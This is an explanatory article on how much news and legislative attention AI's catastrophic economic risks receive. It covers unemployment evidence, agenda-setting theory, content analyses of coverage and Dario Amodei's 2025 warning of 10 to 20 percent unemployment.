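# Media and legislative attention to catastrophic economic risks from AI

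## What counts as a catastrophic economic risk from AI, and how issues reach lawmakers

A catastrophic economic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes economic harm to much of a population at once, through its effects on jobs, incomes, public finances, ownership or the financial system. Warnings of such harm have multiplied since late 2022, when the chatbot ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that produces text, images and computer code on request) to the general public. Newsrooms and legislatures can take up only a few subjects at a time, and they do not always choose those with the best evidence. Since the 1960s, political scientists and communication scholars have studied this selection on issues as different as air pollution and nuclear power.

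Writers on AI disagree about whether its economic dangers get too little attention or too much. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, complain that AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse, weapons and rogue systems and spend relatively little effort on livelihoods. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, worries about overreaction. In Dickinson's account, people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, as they did with the printing press and comic books, and legislators write rules before anyone knows what questions the technology raises. Both complaints could be true, since a legislature can overreact to faked videos while overlooking AI's effects on jobs.

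It is harder to settle how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. On their scale, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. For an economy, $100 billion is a low threshold. It is about 0.3 percent of annual US output, and a 1 percent fall in US share prices erases several times as much on paper. Requiring that much of a population suffer at once sets a higher threshold, but a vague one. Laws and AI companies' safety policies set different thresholds again.

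On average, the experts gave an 11 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from inequality and unemployment, and the same chance from centralization of power, even if governments and firms take pragmatic precautions. Without additional precautions, the figure for centralization of power was 18 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of belief and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold. For that reason, and because the threshold for catastrophe is low, the 11 percent figure for inequality and unemployment is not a forecast of mass unemployment.

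### Four forms of the risk

Mass unemployment is the catastrophic economic risk that people most often have in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a study from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects of AI on the number of jobs. Firms can replace workers whose tasks AI can do, but AI can also make workers more productive, which stimulates demand for labour. The net effect depends on how much more customers buy. If AI doubles what each worker produces, a firm needs 25% fewer workers if sales rise by half, but 50% more if sales triple. Displaced people can also move into tasks that did not exist before, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation generally creates such tasks. Unemployment on a catastrophic scale therefore requires AI to take over work in many occupations faster than new work appears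 and faster than people can retrain. Whether that happens depends largely on whether AI can do a much wider range of things than earlier machines could, because a system that can do most office work may also be able to do most of the new tasks.

A second danger is a fall in consumer demand and tax revenue, which can begin before many people lose their jobs. Hazra and colleagues reason from the permanent income hypothesis, Milton Friedman's theory that people spend according to the income they expect over the long run. When AI makes future earnings hard to predict, workers save more as a precaution, and shops sell less. Wage losses reduce spending further, because wage earners tend to spend more of each dollar than shareholders do. If $100 of income moves from workers who would have spent $90 of it to shareholders who spend $40, consumer spending drops by $50. Firms facing weaker sales then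 cut staff or buy more automation, which reduces total wages again. The investment research firm Citrini described this sequence in a story in February 2026. Governments also lose revenue as more people claim benefits; in the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply roughly four-fifths of federal revenue.

The weakest step in that chain is what happens to the profits, because AI's output still earns income for someone. If owners spend or invest that money, or if competition turns it into lower prices, total demand can hold up even as its makeup changes. Governments can also shift taxes from wages to profits. A collapse would happen only if owners hoarded much of the gain and legislators responded slowly.

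Wealth and bargaining power could also concentrate in a few hands while the economy grows and most people still have work. Hazra and colleagues describe AI adding to the supply of skills that used to be scarce, so that employers pay less for them, while investors, whose wealth comes from owning capital, lose nothing. Workers who are easy to replace cannot credibly threaten to leave, so they lose influence over pay and conditions. Some of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought this the hardest of the risks to address, because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. A political version of the argument holds that ordinary people have influence partly because states and firms need their labour, custom and consent, and that states and firms need these less as AI substitutes for people. None of these changes would happen on an obvious date,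 which makes them hard to turn into a news story.

A financial crisis involves many events with specific dates. AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power borrow to build data centres, and investors price their shares on the expectation of large profits. If the profits come late, share prices fall and some borrowers default. Banks and funds take losses, lend less, and sell other assets to raise cash, which harms firms and households that had no stake in AI. This kind of crisis starts because AI earns less than investors hoped, whereas the collapse in demand starts because AI works well. The two can still overlap, for instance when households that have lost a salary stop paying their mortgages.

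### Labour-market evidence in late 2026

Mass unemployment had not arrived by the end of 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, down 0.1 percentage points from October. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, and the rate excludes anyone who has stopped looking for work. Over the year, the labour force lost 1 million people, and hourly wages rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, but other analysts were alarmed. The labour force can shrink because people retire, immigration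 falls or discouraged workers stop looking, and the unemployment rate does not show which. Rainey attributes part of a gain of 13,000 factory jobs to AI investment.

The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a US payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning the extent to which AI can do or assist with the work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

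The 19 percent figure is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, the first ends at 89 and the second at 110, a difference of about 19 percent. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of displacement across the economy as a whole.

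It is still unclear whether AI is the cause. The pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for interest rates and remote work. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI complements workers. But the gap narrows when they account for education, some of the divergence predates the wide use of generative AI, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP records. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not regard any single study as definitive.

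Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Turnover seems to have fallen, which hurts newcomers but has little effect on total employment. In Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not determine whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, demographic shifts or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study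 also found little evidence that AI explains why young Canadians struggle to find work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

Public worry goes beyond what findings like these show. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62 percent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, but the same study judges that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because firms' use of AI is still modest and the period too short. A newspaper that announced mass unemployment in 2026 would have been wrong, but there was a real change in entry-level hiring, whatever its cause, that lawmakers would have missed if they had never asked about it. Payroll figures also trail events by months and mainly measure one form of the risk, job loss. They don't show who owns AI companies or how much those companies owe, so low unemployment is weak evidence about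 concentration of wealth or a crash.

### Three agendas

Political scientists call the set of issues that get attention an "agenda", and they distinguish agendas by who is paying attention. The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover most at a given time. The policy agenda is the set that legislators and officials are seriously discussing. The decision agenda is a shorter list of issues on which a vote or ruling is near. An issue's salience is its share of all coverage or debate, so it can fall even while the number of articles about the issue grows.

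In France, for example, AI's effects on employment have reached the policy agenda. On 8 April 2026 the National Assembly's social affairs committee held a round table on the foreseeable effects. The record, Assemblée nationale's *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi* (2026), opens with the questions of what people should anticipate and whether they can. Legislators heard from well-chosen experts, including Simon Bunel, one of the economists behind the Banque de France study, and a forecaster from Unedic, the body that runs French unemployment insurance. But there is no vote at a round table, and holding one does not by itself put an issue on the decision agenda.

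Issues can stop at that point for good. In February 1961, with US unemployment near 7 percent, *Time* magazine ran an article on "the automation jobless", one of many on the subject. Congress set up a national commission on technology and automation in 1964. The commission reported in February 1966, and its proposals included a minimum family income. By then unemployment had dropped below 4 percent, and Congress did not vote on the proposal. The House did vote on President Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income in 1970, but as a welfare reform.

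### Theories of attention

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw founded the quantitative study of media agendas with "The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media" (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much space the newspapers, magazines and television news available there gave to each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.96. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the press strongly influences what people think about, whatever its influence on their opinions. But editors may have been following their readers, which a correlation cannot rule out, so later researchers turned to experiments and data over time. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that heavy coverage of job loss will make the public rank it as important even while unemployment stays low,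 but it is less useful for predicting what legislators then do.

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that such concern lasts. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle. At first only experts are interested in a problem, though it is often at its worst then. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. Interest fades as people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. After that the issue regains attention only occasionally, though the agencies and programmes created during the excitement may survive. Downs thought this was most likely to happen to problems that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer entertaining. The gap in young people's employment fits this description closely. A recession that reached most households would not,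 so by Downs's reasoning concern about it should persist.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how an issue moves from general concern to a decision. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport, carrying out 247 interviews in all. Kingdon concluded that three streams run largely independently of one another: problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally a window opens, perhaps because of a crisis or a change of government, and a policy entrepreneur (an advocate willing to invest time and reputation) joins a problem to a ready proposal before the window shuts. Kingdon also distinguished the wider agenda of government from the decision agenda. Only about a quarter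 of the interviewees treated the mass media as important, which casts doubt on any simple route from news coverage to legislation.

Kingdon's theory implies that a warning about AI or a market fall will change little unless somebody already has a bill ready. The content of the bill also matters, because the same alarm about jobs can lead to compensation, such as wider unemployment insurance, or to enablement, such as public money to speed AI adoption, justified as keeping the country from falling behind.

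In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that most policies barely change for years, then change abruptly. They named this pattern punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, specialists and firms controls a subject, and it keeps control as long as outsiders accept a favourable image of what it does. Their best-known case is American nuclear power, which the press presented as progress in the 1950s. Coverage turned hostile well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and opponents took their case to new venues, including courts, state governments and rival committees of Congress. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had stopped ordering new plants. Framing, which means presenting an issue so that some causes, victims or remedies stand out, explains much of this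 pattern. On this theory, policy on AI and work would change little while legislators see AI mainly as a source of growth, then change quickly if that image breaks down and a different committee or level of government takes up the issue. The theory can explain such a change afterwards better than it can predict when one will happen.

All four of these theories start with issues that someone has already raised. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this leaves out one of the two ways people use power. Besides winning open disputes, powerful people prevent them by upholding values and procedures that limit public debate to questions harmless to them. Bachrach and Baratz later called keeping an issue from reaching a decision a "non-decision." Applied to AI, their theory predicts that remedies that threaten powerful firms, such as heavy taxes on automation,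 will fail to reach a vote, with no visible fight over them.

Legislators may also be silent for innocent reasons. They may find the evidence thin, as they reasonably might with the French and Canadian data, or have more urgent business. Matthew Crenson tried to get around this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted smoke controls in 1949, but Gary did so only in 1962. A single company, US Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power alone had deterred people from raising the issue. The comparison helps because pollution was similar in both cities. There is no comparable second case for an economic harm that lies in the future, so a convincing claim of non-decision needs evidence that a proposal existed and that someone acted to stop it.

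### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry influences officials to make policy that serves it instead of the public. George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic statement of the idea, held that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Dickinson applies the idea to AI and adds an explanation from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A rule that favours a few large companies is worth a great deal to each of them and costs each citizen very little, so only the companies organise. Regulators who lack expertise then turn to the industry for it. Capture may produce strict rules if large firms can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot.

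Capture and non-decision are easier to tell apart in theory than in a legislature. Capture usually produces a law or ruling, so one can ask who gained from it, but a non-decision leaves no law or ruling to examine. Lobbying alone proves neither, because a firm may lobby for a policy that also serves the public, or may lobby unsuccessfully. People who agree on the problem also propose different remedies. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the general law of contract, fraud and injury. Hazra and colleagues, who describe leading AI firms as lobbying for favourable policies, want a wider range of people involved when governments write AI rules.

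Olson's reasoning applies especially to the one group for whom there is evidence of harm. Workers laid off from a factory know who they are and can organise, but a graduate whom a firm never hires has no union there, appears in no redundancy notice, and cannot find out whether AI contributed.

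## How much news coverage AI's economic risks receive

Researchers measure news coverage through content analysis, in which they collect articles on a subject and count how many fit each category they have defined. Either the researchers or a language model reads and sorts the articles. Several teams have done this for AI since 2022 and generally find that economic harm is among the AI risks journalists report most, but their counts of "economic harm" can include anything from a studio dropping its illustrators to the collapse of a national labour market.

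### Shares of coverage by type of risk

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched a global news database for English-language online articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, identified the articles that reported an actual or possible harm from AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It then assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers had sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs well, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier either applies a label wrongly or misses cases.)

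Of the 31,252 AI articles the researchers could download, 12,385 reported at least one harm. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category, appearing in 36 percent of these. Malicious use of AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, came second at 33 percent. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20 percent, failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves in 19 percent, misinformation in 19 percent, privacy and security in 15 percent, and overreliance on AI or loss of human autonomy in 9 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in about 14 percent of all 31,252 articles.

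The order of the top two categories depends on the country:

| Country | Articles reporting harm | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% |

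US outlets published nearly two-thirds of the articles, enough to determine the overall ranking. Without them, malicious use would lead by 37 percent to 34. Some national figures also depend heavily on a single outlet. South Africa's high share comes from three websites, and one of them, the *Daily Maverick*, published 148 of the 206 articles. The *Jerusalem Post* published 190 of Israel's 266. Any difference between the two countries may therefore reflect little more than the coverage choices of these two outlets.

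Allaham and colleagues grouped US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right reported socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7 percent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 36.7 percent for outlets on the left. Right-of-centre outlets, a separate group, had the highest share, at 40.2 percent, but about four-fifths of that group's articles came from *Forbes* and *Fortune*, business magazines that have their own reasons to cover jobs and markets. The outlets on the right, which included commentary sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied only about 6 percent of the US articles. They paid more attention to malicious use (43.1 percent) and discrimination (36.1 percent), often complaining that AI products had a left-wing bias. These figures describe a few conservative sites and are weak evidence that conservative readers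 in general hear less about AI and jobs.

The socioeconomic category has six parts: concentration of power and unequal sharing of AI's benefits, inequality and worsening jobs, loss of value for human creative work, reckless competition between AI developers or states, weak governance, and environmental damage. A story about slow regulators or a data centre's carbon emissions counts towards the 36 percent, so that figure probably overstates coverage of economic harm. None of the six parts explicitly includes a financial crash. Allaham and colleagues published figures only for the whole category, which don't show how much of the coverage was about unemployment.

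The same three researchers used a narrower category in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They analysed 16,312 articles reporting harms, from 27 countries, and started from a different list of risks, which other researchers had compiled from government and company policies. Economic risks, meaning risks to labour markets, financial systems and trading, appeared in about 25 percent of the articles. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI, appeared in 7 percent. Journalists therefore wrote about economic risks more often than existential ones, the opposite of the priorities that Hazra and colleagues criticise in AI safety researchers.

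The 25 percent figure is more relevant than the 36 percent figure, but less reliable. GPT-4o's F1 score for the main categories averaged only 0.60. GPT-4o did worst on "structure and power", the study's closest category to concentrated ownership, where it found just 27 percent of the cases that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers therefore left that category out of their results, so there is no figure for one of the main forms of catastrophic economic risk. The two studies also do not independently confirm each other, since they share authors, a news database and a period.

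The findings depend heavily on how researchers categorize risks. The 27-country study groups economic risks with deception and political manipulation as "societal risks." Within North America, right-leaning outlets reported these risks most often, in 58.8 percent of their articles. In the six-country study, which classifies disinformation as malicious use, right-leaning US outlets ranked last in coverage of socioeconomic harm. Readers who look only at the category names could conclude that the right-wing American press is either the most or the least concerned about harm to society.

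In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025 and counted those containing both a term for AI and a word such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". Their share rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with the sharpest growth after 2022. AI risk as a whole has clearly become more prominent in the newspaper. These percentages overstate how much of the coverage is about AI risk, though, because an article can mention AI in one paragraph and a banking crisis in another. Shen also used a computer to group the articles into 18 topics, read 20 leading articles from each, and found that 4 of the topics had almost nothing to do with harm from AI.

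Shen also matched the remaining topics to the MIT categories, and socioeconomic and environmental harm reached higher peaks than any other category. Its early rises came from stories about automation, employment and inequality, and later ones from stories about hiring freezes and firms buying robots during the pandemic. The largest peaks, in 2024 and 2025, came mainly from coverage of data centres' electricity and water use, their carbon emissions, and complaints that they create few permanent jobs. Much of the increase was therefore about power and water supplies, although a graph of the category would seem to show mounting alarm about AI's effect on the economy. In the 27-country study, which ended in October 2024, environmental risks appeared in fewer than 2 percent of articles. The two studies cover different outlets, but the comparison suggests that the contents of a category can change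 quickly.

### Tone and sources

Studies of leading newspapers have found less hype about AI than critics often accuse journalists of. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three prominent US dailies, describes their coverage as cautious in tone and mostly about everyday uses and current effects, with less about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors.

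Reporters' caution about speculation has mixed effects on coverage of catastrophic economic risks from AI. A cautious reporter will treat a company's promises sceptically, but will also be slow to write about an economic collapse that has not happened. This could keep exaggerated benefits and dangers out of the news, along with any real dangers that are still some years away.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, the newspapers were more critical than complaints about hype suggest, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they tended to present AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this serves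 the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who oppose the way firms are introducing AI. Editors could reply that they were describing the likely outcome. The framing still matters for economic policy, because readers who take automation as given will discuss retraining and benefits but may not ask whether firms should automate at all.

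North American news coverage of AI appears more negative than coverage in China, India and the Middle East. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language articles from 12 news organisations in these regions, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to classify each article's tone and identify its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would draw. About 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. The morals of North American articles also focused more on risk, greed and exploitation, and less on progress and cooperation.

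North American coverage of AI seems to be more cautionary than coverage in other regions mostly because North American news is more negative in general. Piper and Pearman examined 1,000 articles per region that their search for "AI" had caught but that were mainly about something else. In North America, 41 percent of these were negative, which made them more negative than the same organisations' articles about AI. The gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once the researchers took tone into account. Within the North American articles on AI, coverage was most negative for politics, law, media and entertainment. Finance and semiconductors, where a financial crisis caused by overinvestment in AI would probably begin, were among the industries with more positive coverage.

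In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied who interprets AI in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven trained coders read the articles and recorded each interpretation of AI, who offered it, and whether it was favourable. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business figures 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent, experts from outside science 6.3 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. Of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, business figures supplied more than a third and politicians less than a tenth.

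About 13 percent of the interpretations concerned economic consequences, and most of those were favourable, describing higher productivity, lower costs and new industries. Politicians and business figures were the most optimistic groups. Campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts were the most critical on economic questions, but even they were favourable slightly more often than not. Lawmakers who relied on these eight newspapers would have read mostly good news about AI's economic effects. However, the articles date from November 2020 to about two weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the debate has changed a great deal since then.

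Zai and colleagues also ran an automated analysis of the same articles, which ranked politicians first, with 33 percent of the voices. The software had counted people the articles named, whether or not they offered an opinion. It also found mostly unfavourable views of AI's economic consequences, whereas the human coders had found mostly favourable ones. Zai and colleagues blame the software's poor handling of context. Language models such as GPT-4o interpret context much better, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful with any automated measure of tone that nobody has checked by hand.

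In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles from 2025 and hand-coded the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. They judged 47 percent of these positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. The most common subject, at 33 percent, was companies' strategy and market position. Coverage was 54 percent positive and 11 percent negative in trade publications, compared with 38 percent positive and 34 percent negative in national news media, which devoted 21 percent of their articles to working life and employees.

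The 47 percent figure should be interpreted with care because the three coders, all journalists, judged tone from the headline and subheading alone. In a first trial with a five-point scale, all three agreed on tone in only a quarter of cases, so they switched to a three-point scale. Articles coded as negative were also not always critical of AI. One example had a headline about the cost to the construction industry of failing to use robots. Roughly a fifth of the negative articles were about companies that used little or no AI, and some presented those companies as falling behind. Because the researchers kept only articles tied to Danish firms, a story about AI and Denmark's tax base would have been excluded unless it also discussed a company.

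The emphasis of news coverage also varies by language. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compared 836 English-language articles on big data and AI with 826 in Spanish, the latest from July 2024. Automation, job displacement and labour conflict were more prominent in the Spanish articles, which came from Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain. Corporate investment and competition between companies were prominent in the English articles and had no real counterpart in the Spanish ones. The study took at most 100 articles per outlet, so its samples show emphasis but can't be used to measure the volume of coverage. But most large counts of AI news include only English-language articles, so they may understate how much attention journalists elsewhere give to work.

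### Layoffs and large-scale scenarios

Suppose one article reports that a software firm has replaced 200 support staff with a chatbot, and another describes how unemployment of 15 percent would affect consumer spending and tax revenue. Allaham and colleagues would count each once, in the same category. Zai and colleagues would record both as unfavourable views of AI's economic consequences. Shen's software grouped words about jobs and employees with words about patients and health. These choices were reasonable for the researchers' questions, but they mean that a large share for "economic risk" could consist of thousands of articles on layoffs and almost none on catastrophe.

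Layoff stories are also very easy to find. Truthdig's opinion article *About That 'AI Job Apocalypse'* points out that between 1.5 million and 2 million Americans are laid off or fired in a typical month, even when the economy is growing. Journalists who want examples of workers losing their jobs to AI therefore have a great many layoffs to choose from, whatever AI's effect on employment. More layoff stories might mean more displacement, more interest among editors, or more companies naming AI as the reason.

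To measure coverage of catastrophic risk, researchers would have to record whether each article describes harm to a firm, an occupation or the whole economy. They would also have to record how the harm comes about, since falling share prices and falling wages are different dangers. Language models could probably do this at little cost. Researchers would find it harder to agree on borderline cases, such as an article that opens with one dismissed copywriter and ends with a forecast for all office work.

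The evidence is also dated. The articles that Allaham and colleagues, Piper and Pearman, and Paganoni and Becerra analysed all date from October 2024 or earlier, before Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. Shen's data and the Danish data end in December 2025, before the Citrini scenario of February 2026. Both events attracted a lot of coverage and concerned harm to a whole economy. The mix of stories in 2026 could easily differ from the mix in 2023, when chatbots were new and their effect on hiring was mostly guesswork.

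Counting articles also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a four-paragraph brief. McCombs and Shaw measured the space given to each issue, but few of the AI studies do anything similar, and they hardly cover radio and television. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected for the six-country study, because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. The most detailed reporting on AI companies' debts is probably in specialist financial publications, which often charge for access.

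### Volume and depth

AI's economic risks receive substantial news coverage. In the broad counts, economic harm was the most reported kind of AI risk, or close to it, and well ahead of human extinction. Several critics think there is too much of this coverage. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* describes a "steady drumbeat" of articles predicting a grim future for white-collar workers, and says AI companies' own leaders often amplify these fears. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* summarises an argument that Conor Smyth made for the media-watch group FAIR. Smyth accuses the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic*, Axios and three broadcasters of exaggerating AI's effect on new graduates' job prospects, which he argues distracts the public from government policies that have reduced entry-level hiring.

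The evidence only partly supports Smyth's charge. Journalists who reported trouble for young workers were describing a real gap, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, but any who stated as fact that AI had caused it went too far. None of these critics counted articles. Like people who complain that the risks are neglected, they are describing their impression of the coverage.

The criticism that the coverage lacks depth has better support. Herfurth and Maddox, in the forthcoming *Mapping the Relationship Between Journalistic Discourse, Tech Industry Layoffs, and Artificial Intelligence*, read long-form American reporting on the mass layoffs at technology companies in 2023 and 2024. Journalists presented AI as both a good and a bad influence on the layoffs but did not challenge its supposed role in them. They also paid little attention to the disproportionate effect on women and racial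 minorities. One would expect the most scrutiny in long articles, so its absence there supports the criticism. However, the study is a close reading of a single episode in one industry, and *Disappointment or hype?* credits journalists at the US dailies with putting vendors' claims into context.

These studies do not show whether large-scale scenarios receive too little or too much coverage, because they never counted such stories separately. Shallow reporting can also exaggerate AI's effects and neglect its larger risks at the same time. A journalist who repeats a company's statement that AI has made 500 jobs unnecessary may be exaggerating what the technology did, since the company might have cut those jobs anyway. The journalist may also never ask what would happen to wages and tax revenue if thousands of other companies did the same.

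## Dario Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment

On 28 May 2025, the US news site Axios published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in its column *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In the US labour force of about 170 million, that would put 17 to 34 million people out of work, compared with about 7 million at the time. The headline was "A white-collar bloodbath". Reporters have since often attributed the word "bloodbath" to Amodei, but it was Axios's and does not appear in any of its quotations from him.

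Axios expected employers to quietly stop creating positions, then stop filling vacancies, and only later replace existing staff with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Amodei thought the economy could grow at 10 percent a year while a fifth of people had no job. He also worried about concentrated wealth and its effect on democracy.

The forecast is less precise than it sounds. Amodei said what "could" happen and gave no probability, and the article does not define an entry-level white-collar job. The loss of entry-level jobs and the rise in unemployment are also separate claims, since a firm that stops hiring graduates raises unemployment only if those graduates don't find other work.

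Amodei complained that the danger was not "on people's radar". Axios wrote that lawmakers "don't get it or don't believe it" and that President Trump had been quiet on the subject. It suggested that the government feared losing ground to China or frightening workers. Its proposed remedies, drawn from conversations with Anthropic and others, included a joint congressional committee on AI and briefings for every member of Congress. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, predicted in the same article that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

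### The token tax

Amodei also proposed a "token tax", named after the small units of text that language models process. Whenever a customer paid to use a model, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. He said the tax was obviously not in his economic interest.

Axios wrote that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. Raising $1 trillion in one year would require AI companies to have revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Revenue of $100 billion would yield $3 billion, or less than $200 for each of 17 million unemployed people. A tax on revenue is harder to avoid than one on profit, which companies can postpone or shift abroad. But this tax would not reach employers who run freely available models on their own computers. It would also fall on the companies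 selling AI, while much of the gain might go to companies that use AI to save on wages.

### From Axios to television and politics

Other outlets picked up the forecast within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) reported it in *Fortune* before noon the same day. Amodei then said on Fox News that "we may indeed have a serious employment crisis on our hands", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*. Transformer's *AI unemployment discourse is heating up* noted that week that he had suggested taxing AI companies on Fox as well. On 30 May the *New York Times* included the prediction in its article "For Some Recent Graduates, the AI Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here".

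Later coverage dropped some of the qualifications. A year later, Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, wrote that Amodei had claimed AI could eliminate 50 percent of white-collar jobs, omitting "entry-level" and so extending the claim to far more people. An article in Fortune (2026) that same month, about the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objections to such warnings, reported Amodei as saying that AI "will" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work. Other executives made larger predictions. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expected AI to replace half of all white-collar workers, according to Wilkins, in *CEOs Say AI Is Poised to Wipe Out an Astonishing Number of Jobs*.

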